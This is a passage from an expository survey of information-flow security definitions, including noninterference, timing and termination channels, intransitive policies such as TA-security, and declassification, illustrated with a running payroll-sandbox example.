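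The device and S can together leak a payroll bit z, although each looks safe on its own. For any bit y chosen beforehand, the published bit is a fair coin toss, and S has no public output. But S sees x before it chooses y, so it can publish z by returning y = z xor x.

| Payroll bit z | Device's random bit x | S returns z xor x | Device publishes x xor y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
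| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last column always equals the first. Wittbold and Johnson devised this scheme, and O'Neill and colleagues present it as a program. The published bits are compatible with every sequence of inputs y, so the definitions that protect only inputs do not detect the leak. The leak comes from S's rule for choosing y. O'Neill and colleagues call such a rule a strategy, a function from everything a user has seen so far to the user's next input. Their definition requires the public outputs to be independent of the strategy. The backup device violates this definition, but satisfies it if it no longer shows x to S.

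Van der Meyden and Zhang prove that protecting inputs is equivalent to protecting strategies in their asynchronous machines, where the secret side can always delay its next action. The two differ in synchronous machines, where all parties must act in step.

McCullough found that composition does not, in general, preserve generalized noninterference, and McLean reports that he therefore abandoned it for a stronger property, restrictiveness. Restrictiveness still does not account for probability, so it would not rule out the 99% program. In *The composability of non-interference*, Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference is preserved when components are joined without feedback. They also gave a method of joining components that works even with feedback. The backup device has feedback, because x goes to S and y comes back. Ordinary payroll operations can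 also create feedback. If R sends S an error message and S then submits a corrected table, engineers cannot simply combine a proof about S's sandbox with a proof about R.

### Programs that never finish

Noninterference for a single program compares the final memories of two runs, on the assumption that both end. The usual way to drop this assumption is termination-insensitive noninterference, which requires the public results to agree only when both runs finish.

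Suppose S keeps a progress log that anyone may read, and a compiler checks that the log reveals nothing about salaries. The check accepts this program:

`if salary > 200000 then loop forever; output "done"`

A missing "done" shows that the salary is above 200,000. Researchers long defended the weaker definition by arguing that a program can leak only one bit per run this way. The attacker also has to wait long enough to be confident that the program has hung and is not just slow.

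Askarov, Hunt and colleagues, in *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit*, showed in 2008 that the one-bit argument fails when a program can print as it runs:

`for i = 0 to max: output i; if i = salary then loop forever`

The program counts upwards and stops at the salary, so the salary is the last number in the log. Checkers built on Denning's ideas accept the program, including Jif for Java, FlowCaml and the SPARK Examiner for Ada. They allow `output i` because the outer loop's condition does not mention the salary, and they allow the inner branch because it assigns nothing public. Crashing at the salary leaks it just as well as hanging, and the paper includes a version that overflows the stack.

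The old definition compared only runs that finish, so a program that prints the salary and then loops forever would satisfy it. Askarov and colleagues therefore based a new definition on the attacker's knowledge, meaning the set of secrets that could have led to what the attacker has seen. Under this definition, the attacker may learn from each new output that the program got that far, but nothing from the value printed. For a deterministic program, this means that all runs with the same public input print the same sequence and differ only in where they stop. The counting program fits this description.

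The definition limits how fast a program can leak. After each output, the program can only produce one fixed next output or stay silent, so an attacker who watches for t outputs can distinguish at most t + 1 cases. Identifying an N-bit secret with certainty therefore takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 outputs, and no attack does better than counting through the possible values. If all secrets are equally likely, the attacker's chance of guessing correctly after t outputs is at most (t + 1)/2ᴺ.

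Askarov and colleagues timed the attack on a 3 GHz processor, using a second process to detect when the number stopped changing. A 32-bit secret took under six seconds. At that rate, they estimated, a credit card number of about 50 bits would take about eighteen and a half days, and a 128-bit encryption key is out of reach. The key would take roughly 10²² years. An 18-bit salary would leak in less than a thousandth of a second, and a program stopped after a minute could still leak about 35 bits. The weaker definition therefore gives good protection to a long random key and practically none to a salary.

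Even that protection depends on the program being deterministic. S might start eighteen threads, which run side by side, and give each one a different bit of the salary. Each thread loops forever if its bit is 0 and otherwise prints its own number. A checker that examines each thread separately accepts them all, but the log reveals the whole salary after one short wait.

The stronger alternative is progress-sensitive noninterference. *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (2025) defines it as requiring that two runs whose inputs look the same to the observer also look the same as they execute, including whether they continue. A checker can enforce it by rejecting any program in which a secret might decide whether a loop ends, as the rules of O'Neill and colleagues do, but this excludes many ordinary programs. In *Reconciling progress-insensitive noninterference and declassification*, Bay and Askarov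 describe the usual compromise: developers accept the weaker property for code that they trust not to exploit the difference, and need the stronger one for untrusted code. Code from a language model belongs with the untrusted code, although *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves a termination-insensitive form of probabilistic noninterference for its formal language for agent programs.

Rushby's model of a whole machine assumes that every action finishes, because step gives a next state for each one. If a real signing operation could freeze the processor, S would stop getting results because of something K did, and a proof in that model would not rule this out. The engineers have to show separately that every operation finishes.

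### Time as something the observer cannot see

A hang is an extreme delay, and most definitions ignore ordinary delays too. In the model of O'Neill and colleagues, users see events in order but not when they happen. Van der Meyden and Zhang go further in the version of their model where domains observe states. They delete immediate repetitions from what a domain has seen, because counting them would be a way of telling time. An observer who sees 0, 0, 0, 1 therefore has the same view as one who sees 0, 1.

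Suppose that on the restoring machine, where K's "sign" puts the shared register back as it found it, "sign" takes 3 milliseconds, "read" takes 1, and S can consult a clock. S notes the time, reads the register and notes the time again. Usually 1 millisecond has passed, but if K signed something in between, 4 have. S therefore learns when the company signs its updates, as it did on the clearing machine. If the signing time depends on the digits of the key, S also learns something about those digits. The earlier theorem that K does not interfere with S still holds, because it concerns the results of "read", which never change.

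To bring the channel within the theorem, we add the clock to the state and give S an action that returns the time. The proof then fails at local respect, because "sign" advances the clock by 3 milliseconds, which S can observe.

Even if every signature takes exactly 3 milliseconds, the proof still fails, because S can distinguish a signature from no signature. The time at which S runs must not depend on K. One solution is to divide time into slots of, say, 10 milliseconds and give them to K and S alternately. K has to finish or pause within its slot, and the processor idles for any time K leaves unused. S's clock readings then depend only on how many of its own slots have passed, and local respect holds again. However, S gets only half the machine's time, even when K does nothing.

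Slots control when S starts, but S can also time its own actions. K may have pushed S's data out of the processor's cache, a small fast memory, so that S's next read takes longer. The proof must therefore also require that the duration of each of S's actions depends only on what S may observe. Engineers have to model the cache and any other hardware that affects speed, and reset that hardware between slots. The reset must take the same time whatever K did. Research on timing in the seL4 kernel has to deal with such hardware.

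Removing S's clock may not stop it from timing actions, because a program can often make its own clock. If S can run two threads with shared memory, one can count upwards while the other reads the count before and after the action being timed. *Architectural Refinement and Notions of Intransitive Noninterference* (van der Meyden, 2012) proves that a deterministic system secure in the purge sense stays secure if its domains observe less. A proof for an S with a clock therefore also covers an S without one, but a proof for an S without a clock does not cover an S with one.

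The analyst can also learn from when the table arrives. S can finish its table of averages, wait a number of seconds equal to the third digit of someone's salary, and only then submit the table. R can remove this channel by always delivering at a fixed hour. If S has not finished by then, R has to send something else, and even a fixed failure message leaks one bit, because S can choose whether to finish in time.

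## Policies that allow flow only through a named component

Even if R always delivers at a fixed hour, what it delivers has to depend on the payroll file, and the purge definition forbids that. The policy lets S influence R and R influence A, but doesn't let S influence A directly, so purging for A deletes everything S did, including submitting the table.

Rushby could make sense of such a policy under the old definition only if the middle component consisted of two unconnected halves, one that receives and one that sends.

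Rushby's main example is a device that encrypts network messages. Its "red" side handles plain text and its "black" side connects to the network. Message bodies must pass through an encryption unit. Headers must stay readable for network switches, so they pass through a separate bypass unit. The black side gets all its data from the red side, so the policy can't forbid it from learning anything about the red side. The policy should require only that everything it learns comes through one of the two units. In 1982, Goguen and Meseguer proposed a way to express such policies, but it was incorrect. Rushby credits Haigh and Young with the first satisfactory treatment.

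### Keeping the actions that R could have passed on

Haigh and Young's idea is to delete an action by S only if no later action by R could have carried its effects to A. Whether to delete an action therefore depends on what happens after it. Rushby expresses this with a function called sources. For a history α and an observer u, sources(α, u) is the set of domains from which information could still reach u during α:

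- sources(α, u) is {u} if α is empty;
- if α is an action a followed by β, and dom(a) may influence at least one domain in sources(β, u), then sources(α, u) is sources(β, u) with dom(a) added;
- if α is an action a followed by β, and dom(a) may influence none of those domains, then sources(α, u) is just sources(β, u).

The modified purge, ipurge, keeps an action if its domain is among the sources at that point:

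- ipurge(α, u) is empty if α is empty;
- if α is an action a followed by β, and dom(a) is in sources(α, u), then ipurge(α, u) is a followed by ipurge(β, u);
- otherwise ipurge(α, u) is ipurge(β, u).

The definition of security is the same as before, with ipurge in place of purge:

output(run(s₀, α), a) = output(run(s₀, ipurge(α, dom(a))), a).

Suppose P records the salaries, S reads them and submits a table, P records a pay rise, and R releases the table. To find what A may learn, we work backwards from the last action.

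| Action, last first | dom | Relevant arrow | sources from this action onwards | ipurge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| release | R | R ⇝ A | {A, R} | keeps it |
| record a pay rise | P | none from P to A or R | {A, R} | deletes it |
| submit a result | S | S ⇝ R | {A, R, S} | keeps it |
| read payroll | S | S ⇝ R | {A, R, S} | keeps it |
| record salaries | P | P ⇝ S | {A, R, S, P} | keeps it |

The ordinary purge keeps only "release", while ipurge keeps four of the five actions. Ipurge keeps P's first action because S acts after it, and removes the second, which recorded the pay rise, because S does not act again. Information about the rise therefore had no permitted way to reach A, so the analyst must see the same folder whether or not P recorded it. A machine would fail this test if R looked up the latest total in the payroll file while releasing the table, because the policy has no arrow from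 P to R.

The change does not weaken the protection of the signing key. K has no arrow to any other domain, so it never becomes a source for one, and ipurge deletes all of K's actions just as purge does. Rushby proved that the two purges are identical whenever the policy is transitive, and he suggested treating the old definition as a special case of the new one.

### The unwinding condition that changes

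Of the three unwinding conditions, output consistency and local respect stay the same. Only step consistency changes, to a condition that Rushby calls weak step consistency:

if s ~u t and s ~dom(a) t, then step(s, a) ~u step(t, a).

The old condition applied whenever s ~u t. Suppose two states of the payroll machine differ only in the contents of R's inbox. A cannot see the inbox, so the states look the same to A, but after R's release A's folder holds different tables, which violates the old condition. The new condition does not apply, because it also requires the two states to look the same to R. What A sees after an action may now depend on what A could already see and on what the acting domain could see.

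The proof is again by induction on α, but it has to follow several domains at once. It shows that if s and t look the same to every domain in sources(α, u), then run(s, α) ~u run(t, ipurge(α, u)). The inductive step takes α to be an action a followed by β.

If ipurge deletes a, then the policy does not allow dom(a) to influence any domain in sources(β, u). By local respect, step(s, a) looks like s to each of these domains, and therefore like t, so the claim for β covers the remaining actions.

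If ipurge keeps a, both runs execute it, and the two new states must look the same to each domain v in sources(β, u). If dom(a) may not influence v, local respect means that a changes nothing visible to v in either run. If dom(a) may influence v, then dom(a) is in sources(α, u), so s and t look the same to both dom(a) and v, and weak step consistency applies.

Starting both runs in s₀ and applying output consistency gives the definition of security. Rushby also checked the argument with a theorem prover, partly because earlier attempts had failed.

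Haigh and Young had published their own unwinding theorem, which keeps the old step consistency condition and changes local respect instead. Rushby thought the theorem was either false or else true for very few systems. In his small example, two domains each set a register, a third stores the sum of those registers in another register, and a fourth reads the sum. This machine follows its policy, but step consistency fails because the change in the sum depends on registers that the fourth domain cannot see. One could count those registers as visible to the fourth domain, but then nothing in the proof would distinguish this machine from an insecure one in which the fourth domain reads them directly.

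The weaker condition also makes ordinary access control usable for such policies. Rushby's earlier theorem required that if u may influence v, then v may observe everything that u may observe. Along the chain of arrows, this would let the analyst read R's inbox and S's copy of the payroll file. The new version drops this requirement and, apart from the reference monitor assumptions, requires only that the policy let u influence v whenever u may alter a location that v may observe. The company can therefore let S write to R's inbox and R write to A's folder, provided that neither P nor S can alter anything that A can read.

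*Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference Revisited* (Eggert and van der Meyden, 2016) lists several large projects that have verified policies of this kind for separation kernels, which are small operating-system cores that keep components apart. The seL4 proof also covers such a policy.

### Learning what no release component could know

In *What is intransitive noninterference?* (1999), Roscoe and Goldsmith argued that Haigh and Young's definition permits too much, and they proposed two replacements. Van der Meyden showed that one of them is equivalent to the ordinary purge definition. The payroll machine fails that definition, so adopting that replacement would again keep the averages from the analyst.

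Van der Meyden (2015) made an objection that still allows the release. In a version of his example adapted to the payroll machine, the company splits the work between two sandboxes, S₁ and S₂, each with its own release component, R₁ or R₂. The policy is S₁ ⇝ R₁, S₂ ⇝ R₂, R₁ ⇝ A and R₂ ⇝ A. The machine also keeps a hidden record of which sandbox submitted first. Once both tables have arrived, the analyst's folder shows a 1 if S₁ submitted first and a 2 if S₂ did.

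This machine satisfies Haigh and Young's definition. If both sandboxes submit and both components then release, ipurge for A deletes nothing, so the two histories that the definition compares are identical. More generally, whenever the folder shows a number, ipurge has kept both first submissions in their original order.

Neither release component had enough information to reveal to the analyst which sandbox submitted first. R₁ may know only that S₁ submitted, and R₂ only that S₂ did, so they could not work out the order even by combining their information. In *On Notions of Causality and Distributed Knowledge*, van der Meyden (2008) proposed that a domain should know about others only what the domains allowed to affect it could work out together. Without this requirement, S₁ could leak information about somebody's salary by submitting early or late depending on its value, even if R₁ and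 R₂ checked every word of the tables.

Van der Meyden's stronger definition, TA-security, describes the most that each domain may know. It uses a function ta, which removes the last action of a history instead of the first:

- ta_u(α) is ε, an empty record, if α is empty;
- if α is β followed by an action a, and dom(a) may not influence u, then ta_u(α) is ta_u(β);
- if α is β followed by an action a, and dom(a) may influence u, then ta_u(α) is the triple (ta_u(β), ta_dom(a)(β), a).

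The triple contains what u could already know, what the acting domain could know, and the action itself. A system is TA-secure if, whenever two histories give u the same record, u sees the same thing after both.

Write sub₁ and sub₂ for the two submissions and rel₁ and rel₂ for the releases. After sub₁ and then sub₂, R₁'s record is (ε, ε, sub₁), because S₂ may not influence R₁. After sub₂ and then sub₁, R₁'s record is the same. R₂'s record is (ε, ε, sub₂) either way, and A's is still empty. When rel₁ and rel₂ follow, A's record after either order becomes

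((ε, (ε, ε, sub₁), rel₁), (ε, ε, sub₂), rel₂).

The analyst must therefore see the same thing after both orders. The folder shows a 1 after one order and a 2 after the other, so the machine is not TA-secure.

In *The Complexity of Intransitive Noninterference*, Eggert, van der Meyden and colleagues (2011) worked out exactly what TA-security adds to Haigh and Young's definition. A system is TA-secure if it satisfies that definition and if swapping two neighbouring actions can change what u sees only when both actions may influence u, or may both influence some domain that acts from that point on. If both sandboxes submitted to a single R, R could observe the order of the submissions and pass it on, and TA-security would let the analyst learn it.

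Rushby had proved that his three conditions are sufficient for Haigh and Young's definition, but not that they are necessary. Van der Meyden found that they are instead sound and complete for TA-security, meaning that any system that meets them is TA-secure and any TA-secure system can be proved secure with them. Systems that engineers had already verified with Rushby's conditions were therefore TA-secure as well. The machine with the hidden record cannot meet the conditions. When R₂ releases its table and the number appears, weak step consistency requires that R₂ or A could already distinguish the two orders. The other conditions rule this out, because S₁ may not influence R₂ and neither sandbox may influence A.

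Eggert and colleagues note that completeness does not guarantee that a TA-secure system has suitable relations on its own states. Suitable relations always exist for an equivalent "unfolded" system, which has a separate state for every possible history and therefore infinitely many states. Van der Meyden also proved that access-control systems compatible with a policy are TA-secure, and that every TA-secure system can be interpreted as an access-control system. These results apply to deterministic machines. In *Intransitive Noninterference in Nondeterministic Systems*, Engelhardt, van der Meyden and Zhang propose several ways to extend the definition to nondeterministic ones.

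### Passing on something R never saw

TA-security limits what R may learn, but it does not require R to learn the information it passes on. Suppose S puts its table in a sealed envelope that R can only forward. R sees the same thing whether the envelope is full or empty, while the analyst opens it and reads the table. This machine is TA-secure because the policy permits R to learn the contents.

The company put R in the middle to check the table, so it would want a definition that rejects this machine. Van der Meyden's TO-security rejects it by replacing ta_dom(a)(β), what the acting domain could know, with a list of everything that domain has actually seen and done. Roscoe and Goldsmith's other replacement is closely related to TO-security.

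The ordinary purge definition implies TO-security, which implies TA-security, which implies Haigh and Young's definition. The reverse implications do not hold in general, but all four definitions are equivalent when the policy is transitive. The table applies them to the three payroll machines.

| Definition | R reads the table and releases it | R forwards a sealed envelope | Folder shows which sandbox was first | Can a program check any finite system? |
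|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary purge | fails | fails | fails | yes, in polynomial time |
| TO-security | passes | fails | fails | no |
| TA-security | passes | passes | fails | yes, in polynomial time |
| Haigh and Young | passes | passes | passes | yes, in polynomial time |

### What it costs to check a finite system

The last column comes from Eggert and colleagues. To check Haigh and Young's definition, their procedure takes an action a and an observer u that dom(a) may not influence. It runs two copies of the system from the same state, one with a and one without, then gives both the same further actions, all by domains that dom(a) may not influence. If the copies can reach states that look different to u, the system is insecure, and the sequence of actions shows how the leak happens. Eggert and colleagues proved that leaving out the other actions never causes the procedure to miss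 an insecure system. For TA-security, a further search starts one copy after a then b and the other after b then a.

For a system with n states, m actions and d domains, the running time is at most proportional to n²md for the ordinary purge, n³m²d for Haigh and Young's definition and n³m³d for TA-security. The best earlier bound for Haigh and Young's definition was doubly exponential. *Complexity and Unwinding for Intransitive Noninterference* (Eggert, Schnoor and colleagues, 2013) improved the bounds again with new unwinding conditions that are sound and complete for Haigh and Young's definition and for TA-security.

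These procedures are practical only for small models. With 1,000 states, 20 actions and 5 domains, the bound for TA-security is about 40 trillion steps. Ten more bits of memory can multiply the number of states by 1,024 and the bound by about a billion. An engineer could check a model of the payroll machine's inboxes and folders this way, but would need a proof for the machine's operating system.

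No procedure can check TO-security for every finite system, even if the policy is fixed and has only four domains. This is because a domain's list of everything it has seen can grow without limit, although the machine has finitely many states. Eggert and colleagues proved this by building machines whose security depends on the answer to Post's correspondence problem, which asks whether one can choose a sequence of positions in two lists of words so that joining the words at those positions gives the same text from both lists. No procedure can solve that problem for every pair of lists. A company that wants to rule out sealed envelopes would therefore have to prove that its own machine has none, or check that R can read its inbox.

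### Policies that change while the system runs

So far the arrows have been fixed, but a company may want to change them while S is running. Leslie's *Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference* extended Rushby's framework to policies that change during execution by adding a condition, "policy respect", to Rushby's unwinding theorem.

Changing the policy can itself leak information. Suppose a security officer, O, can start a secret investigation, during which R may not send anything to the analyst, A. The policy has an arrow from R to A before the investigation but not during it, and it never has an arrow from O to anyone. The machine delivers tables before an investigation and blocks them during one, so it always follows the current policy. But when A receives a table, A learns that no investigation has started, which is information about O. Eggert, Schnoor and Wilke use an example of this form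 in *Noninterference with Local Policies* (2012). They call an arrow like the one from R to A "useless" because no system can use it without violating another part of the policy.

Leslie's definition does not detect this leak. Consider the histories "start investigation, release" and "release". Purging the longer history for A deletes "start investigation". Leslie's definition then applies the policy in force during the investigation, which forbids R from influencing A, so it also deletes "release". The shorter history keeps its only action. Because the purged histories differ, the definition does not require the analyst to see the same thing after both. Eggert, Schnoor and Wilke instead apply the policy for the state where the investigation did not start, which allows R to influence A. Both histories then purge to "release", so the analyst must see the same thing after both, and the machine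 fails their definition.

Policies that change over time are harder to check than fixed ones. When information may travel through intermediate domains, the problem is NP-complete, so there is probably no fast general method, although checking remains manageable for a small number of domains. Checking becomes easy again if each domain may know which domains can currently influence it.

Both Leslie's definition and this later one reduce to Haigh and Young's when the policy never changes, so the machine that reveals which sandbox was first would satisfy them too. Eggert and van der Meyden therefore generalised TA-security to changing policies, and found two reasonable ways to do it. One gives priority to the arrows that are present, and would let the table reach the analyst even though its arrival reveals something about O, while the other gives priority to the missing arrows and would forbid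 the delivery. The two agree exactly when the policy is "local", a condition on what each domain may know about the current policy. The company's simplest solution is to add an arrow from O to A and tell the analyst when releases stop.

### What the policy leaves out

These definitions all control the route information takes. They help the company because S can be any program, and the engineers need to examine only R, which they wrote and can keep small. But the policy doesn't restrict what R may pass on. In the definition of ta, every action may transmit everything its domain could know. Eggert and colleagues therefore call such definitions very liberal, and note that in practice one usually wants to release only part of what the sender knows.

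Rushby mentions the same gap in a footnote about his encryption device, calling it "a separate problem" to specify what the two units in the middle must do. An encryption unit that sent every message on in plain text would satisfy his policy. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) makes a similar distinction for groups of language-model agents. It separates permission to deliver a message from permission to authorise a payment or carry it out, because an agent may forward a claim of approval without the right to approve.

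On the payroll machine, R could copy its inbox to the analyst's folder without computing or checking anything. If S submitted the whole payroll file, the analyst would receive every salary in the company, and the machine would still be TA-secure. To prevent this, the company also has to limit what R releases.

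## Stating what may be released, where and when

A company may want to limit more than the route that released information takes. Sabelfeld and Sands (2009), in *Declassification*, sorted these limits by what information a program releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when.

A policy that states only what may be released, or only where or when, can leave a gap. For example, a policy may let a shop log at most four digits of a customer's credit card number for each purchase, without restricting who chooses the digits. An attacker who can choose them can select four different digits each time and learn all sixteen after four purchases with the same card.

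The route policies partly specify where information may be released, because they name the domain it must pass through. Sabelfeld and Sands call this level locality and distinguish it from code locality, which allows a release only at marked places in a program's text.

### What: runs that agree on the released values

Under noninterference, all secrets must look the same to the observer. A release lets the observer tell some of them apart, so one can state what a program may release by sorting the possible secrets into groups and requiring that secrets in the same group look the same. If a program may reveal only whether a number is odd or even, the odd numbers form one group and the even numbers the other. If it may reveal only a department's average salary, each group contains all the payrolls with the same average. Noninterference puts all the secrets in one group.

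Sabelfeld and Myers, in *A Model for Delimited Information Release*, let programmers write these groups into the program itself. The expression declassify(e) has the same value as e, and marks e as something the program may make public. Their property, delimited release, applies to a program containing declassify(e₁), …, declassify(eₙ). The program is secure if, for any two starting memories that

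- agree on all public variables, and
- give each of the expressions e₁, …, eₙ the same value,

the final memories also agree on all public variables, provided both runs finish. The second condition uses the values of the expressions in the starting memories, before the program has changed anything.

To apply this to the payroll example, we treat S and R as one program. It starts with the salaries of a ten-person department in secret variables and ends with a public variable `avg`, which A reads:

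`avg := declassify((ana + ben + s3 + … + s10) / 10)`

This program violates noninterference because `avg` depends on the salaries. It satisfies delimited release because any two payrolls with the same average produce the same `avg`. The analyst learns the average but can't tell, for instance, whether Ana and Ben have swapped salaries.

### Laundering a salary through the average

Now suppose the program first overwrites everyone else's salary with Ana's:

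`ben := ana; s3 := ana; …; s10 := ana`

`avg := declassify((ana + ben + s3 + … + s10) / 10)`

The second line is unchanged, but the "average" it releases is now Ana's salary. Sabelfeld and Myers call this a laundering attack, because the program passes information through a release meant for something else. On the payroll machine, S could do the overwriting and R could do the averaging. Someone who inspected only R would find correct code that releases only averages.

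Two payrolls that differ only in who earns what show why the definition rejects the program.

| | Payroll 1 | Payroll 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 68,000 | 52,000 |
| Ben | 52,000 | 68,000 |
| The other eight together | 380,000 | 380,000 |
| Average of all ten | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| `avg` after the laundering program | 68,000 | 52,000 |

Both payrolls give the marked expression the value 50,000, so the public results must be equal, but the laundering program produces 68,000 for one and 52,000 for the other.

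Laundering can also work one bit at a time. In another of their examples, a shopping program may reveal only whether the secret amount h in a customer's wallet covers the price k. If it does, the program subtracts k from the wallet and adds it to a public total. An attacker sets the price to 8, then 4, 2 and 1. A wallet holding 13 passes the first test and drops to 5, passes the second and drops to 1, fails the third and passes the fourth, so the public total ends at 13, the whole secret amount. Delimited release rejects the attack because it evaluates the marked expression, h ≥ k, only in the starting memory. If wallets holding 12 and 13 both cover the starting price, they should lead to the same public total, but the totals are 12 and 13.

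Sabelfeld and Myers give a compiler check that enforces delimited release. Besides the usual tracking of labels, it rejects any program that changes a variable and later uses it in a declassified expression. The check is stricter than the definition. The lecture slides *Dimensions of Declassification in Theory and Practice* include a program that swaps two salaries before averaging them. The swap doesn't affect the average, so the program satisfies the definition, but the check rejects it because the swap changes two of the averaged variables.

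The payroll company can't rely on such a check if S is arbitrary code. It could instead have R read the payroll file and compute the averages, which requires a new arrow from P to R. Having R compare S's table with the true averages and refuse a wrong one is not enough, because S could signal one bit by choosing whether to submit a wrong table. Delimited release holds for every S only if nothing S does affects what the analyst receives, and then, as with Lampson's masking, there is no reason to run S.

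### Two averages and one salary

Delimited release doesn't prevent the analyst from combining permitted results. Suppose the company releases the average salary of all ten people in January, which is 50,000. Ana leaves, nobody else's pay changes, and in February the company releases the average of the remaining nine, which is 48,000. The analyst multiplies and subtracts:

10 × 50,000 − 9 × 48,000 = 500,000 − 432,000 = 68,000.

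Ana earned 68,000. The policy allows each release on its own, and neither alone reveals her salary. The January average is compatible with her earning anything from 0 to 500,000, and the February average doesn't include her salary. A rule that R may release averages only for groups of at least five people would allow both.

Delimited release would not detect the problem even if a single program made both releases, because any two payrolls that agree on both averages also agree on Ana's salary. A program that marks both averages can therefore also contain `out := ana` and still satisfy the definition. The definition guarantees that a program reveals no more than the marked expressions reveal together. The company has to decide whether revealing that much is acceptable, given everything else the analyst has received. Measuring how many bits a set of releases gives away is a separate problem.

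Marked expressions can also reveal more than they seem to. Sabelfeld and Sands point out that the definition treats releasing an expression e the same as releasing a reversible function of e. Suppose a program marks the encrypted form of Ana's salary, and different salaries always have different encrypted forms. Two payrolls that agree on the encrypted form then also agree on the salary. The definition therefore allows the program to publish the salary unencrypted, because it ignores how hard it is to compute the salary from its encrypted form.

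The definition also assumes that a program releases all of its marked expressions. Sabelfeld and Myers note that it therefore can't express a rule such as "either Ana's salary or Ben's, but not both". It can still express some conditions on public values. For example, `declassify(ana * approved)` reveals Ana's salary if the public variable `approved` starts at 1 and nothing if it starts at 0.

### Where: marked points and what the observer knows

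Delimited release compares only the start and the end of a run. A program that executes `out := ana` and later `out := declassify(ana)` therefore satisfies it, even though Ana's salary becomes public before the marked release. This matters if the program was supposed to wait for something, such as a payment, before releasing the salary.

Askarov and Sabelfeld (2007), in *Gradual Release*, required that an observer learn about secrets only when the program executes a declassification. Their observer knows the program, sees the public variables at the start, and then sees every assignment to a public variable as well as the end of the program. Each of these observations is an event, and an assignment that uses declassify is a release event. After events ℓ₁, …, ℓᵢ, the observer's knowledge is a set:

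K(ℓ₁, …, ℓᵢ) is the set of all starting memories that have the same values for the public variables and from which the program finishes and produces events beginning with ℓ₁, …, ℓᵢ.

A smaller set means more knowledge, because the observer has ruled out more possibilities. A program satisfies gradual release if

K(ℓ₁, …, ℓᵢ) = K(ℓ₁, …, ℓᵢ₋₁)

for every event ℓᵢ, in every run that finishes, that is not a release event.

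In a run with only two employees, Ana and Ben, each earns 40, 50 or 60 thousand, so the observer starts with nine possible payrolls. Ana actually earns 60 thousand and Ben earns 40 thousand.

| Statement | Observer sees | Payrolls still possible (Ana, Ben) | Release event? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `note := 0` | 0 | all nine | no |
| `total := declassify(ana + ben)` | 100 | (40, 60), (50, 50), (60, 40) | yes |
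| `half := total / 2` | 50 | (40, 60), (50, 50), (60, 40) | no |
| `out := ana` | 60 | (60, 40) | no |

The second statement reduces the set from nine payrolls to three, which gradual release allows because the statement is a release. The third publishes a number that the observer could already work out, so the set stays the same. The fourth reduces the set to one payroll but is not a release, so the program violates gradual release, which it would satisfy without that statement.

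The observer can also learn from a release that doesn't happen. If Ana earns 50 or less, the program `if ana > 50 then total := declassify(ana + ben)` ends without a release, and the observer learns that she earns 50 or less. The end of the program is not a release event, so the definition rejects this program. It accepts a version that first declassifies the result of the test and then branches on that public result. The compiler check that enforces gradual release therefore forbids any declassification inside a branch or loop that depends on a secret.

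Some earlier definitions of where a program may release information check each step as if the secrets could have changed since the previous one. They reject `out := declassify(ana); out := ana`, although the second statement reveals nothing new. Gradual release accepts this program because the second statement doesn't change what the observer knows.

However, gradual release puts no limit on how much the observer learns at a release event. The laundering program satisfies it, because overwriting secret variables produces no visible event and the observer learns Ana's salary at a marked release. In the payroll example, the definition would ensure that information gets out only when R releases something, but R could still declassify the entire payroll file.

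### When: release after a condition

Sabelfeld and Sands divide policies about when information may be released into three kinds. Some require that an attacker can't learn a whole secret within a time that is practical given the secret's length. Others allow a leak if its probability is small enough. The third kind allows a release only in a certain order relative to other events. For example, a customer may receive a software key only after the company has confirmed the payment.

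*Unwinding Conditional Noninterference* (Zhang, 2010) expresses the third kind of policy for whole machines by attaching a condition to each forbidden influence. Whether purging deletes an action from a history then depends on what comes before and after it. Goguen and Meseguer's 1982 paper already allowed conditions on earlier actions. Conditions on later actions can express the route policies, in which S may influence A only if R acts afterwards.

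Suppose a finance manager, F, must approve the payroll release. The policy lets R's "release" action influence A only after F has taken the action "approve". In the history "release, approve, release", purging for A deletes the first "release" and keeps the second. The analyst's folder must therefore look as if the first release had never happened, so the machine may deliver nothing before the approval. As in the secret investigation example, the policy also needs an arrow to A, this time from F.

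Programming languages can attach such a condition to the data. *Compositional security definitions for higher-order where declassification* (Menz, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) uses labels with locks, an idea from an earlier system called Flow Locks. In its example, a conference's software must not publish the list of accepted papers before the committee has made its decisions. Each paper's label lets the public see it only while the lock `published` is open, and the program opens the lock after checking the date. In this language a lock stays open only while one part of the program runs, so the labels control where in the program a release happens. In the original Flow Locks, a program could open a lock and leave it open, so the labels controlled when a release happened.

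Menz and colleagues also address programs that pass functions to one another. Earlier definitions of this kind treat a function that copies a secret to a public variable as secure, because it does nothing until it is called, so they can find the leak only by examining a complete program. Menz and colleagues define security for functions too, treating two functions as looking the same to the observer if, given inputs that look the same, they return results that look the same. Their definition stops requiring two runs to look the same once a run has performed a declassification that reveals new information to the observer. Under this definition, a developer can prove a library secure once and reuse the proof in every program that uses it. If the company built R from several library functions, it would not have to prove each function secure again whenever it changed another part of R.

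A company may also want to withdraw a permission. *Sound Enforcement of Dynamic Release Information Flow Policy* (2026) concerns dynamic release, a policy by Li and Zhang that lets restrictions both loosen and tighten. The policy covers declassification, the erasure of data after use, and the revocation of access. A definition of such a policy must specify whether a program may repeat information it released before the restrictions tightened. For example, if the company withdraws the analyst's access in March, it must decide whether a March report may still include January's average.

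### Four principles, and one definition tested against them

With so many definitions available, Sabelfeld and Sands proposed four principles as sanity checks. Delimited release satisfies three of them.

A definition of security is semantically consistent if replacing code that contains no declassification with equivalent code never changes whether a program is secure. Delimited release satisfies this because it depends only on a program's starting and final memories. Definitions that count a program as secure only if a compiler's check accepts it can't satisfy this. Such a check typically rejects `if ana > ana then out := 0`, although this is equivalent to doing nothing.

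Conservativity requires that a program with no declassification be secure exactly when it satisfies noninterference. Delimited release is conservative because it requires a program with no marked expressions to give the same public result for every pair of memories that agree on the public variables.

Under monotonicity of release, adding a declassification can't make a secure program insecure. Delimited release requires matching results only for pairs of memories that agree on every expression the programmer has marked for declassification. Marking more expressions can only reduce the number of these pairs, so it can't create a new violation.

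Non-occlusion means that a declassification can't hide some other leak. Delimited release fails this test:

`if false then out := declassify(ana) else out := ana`

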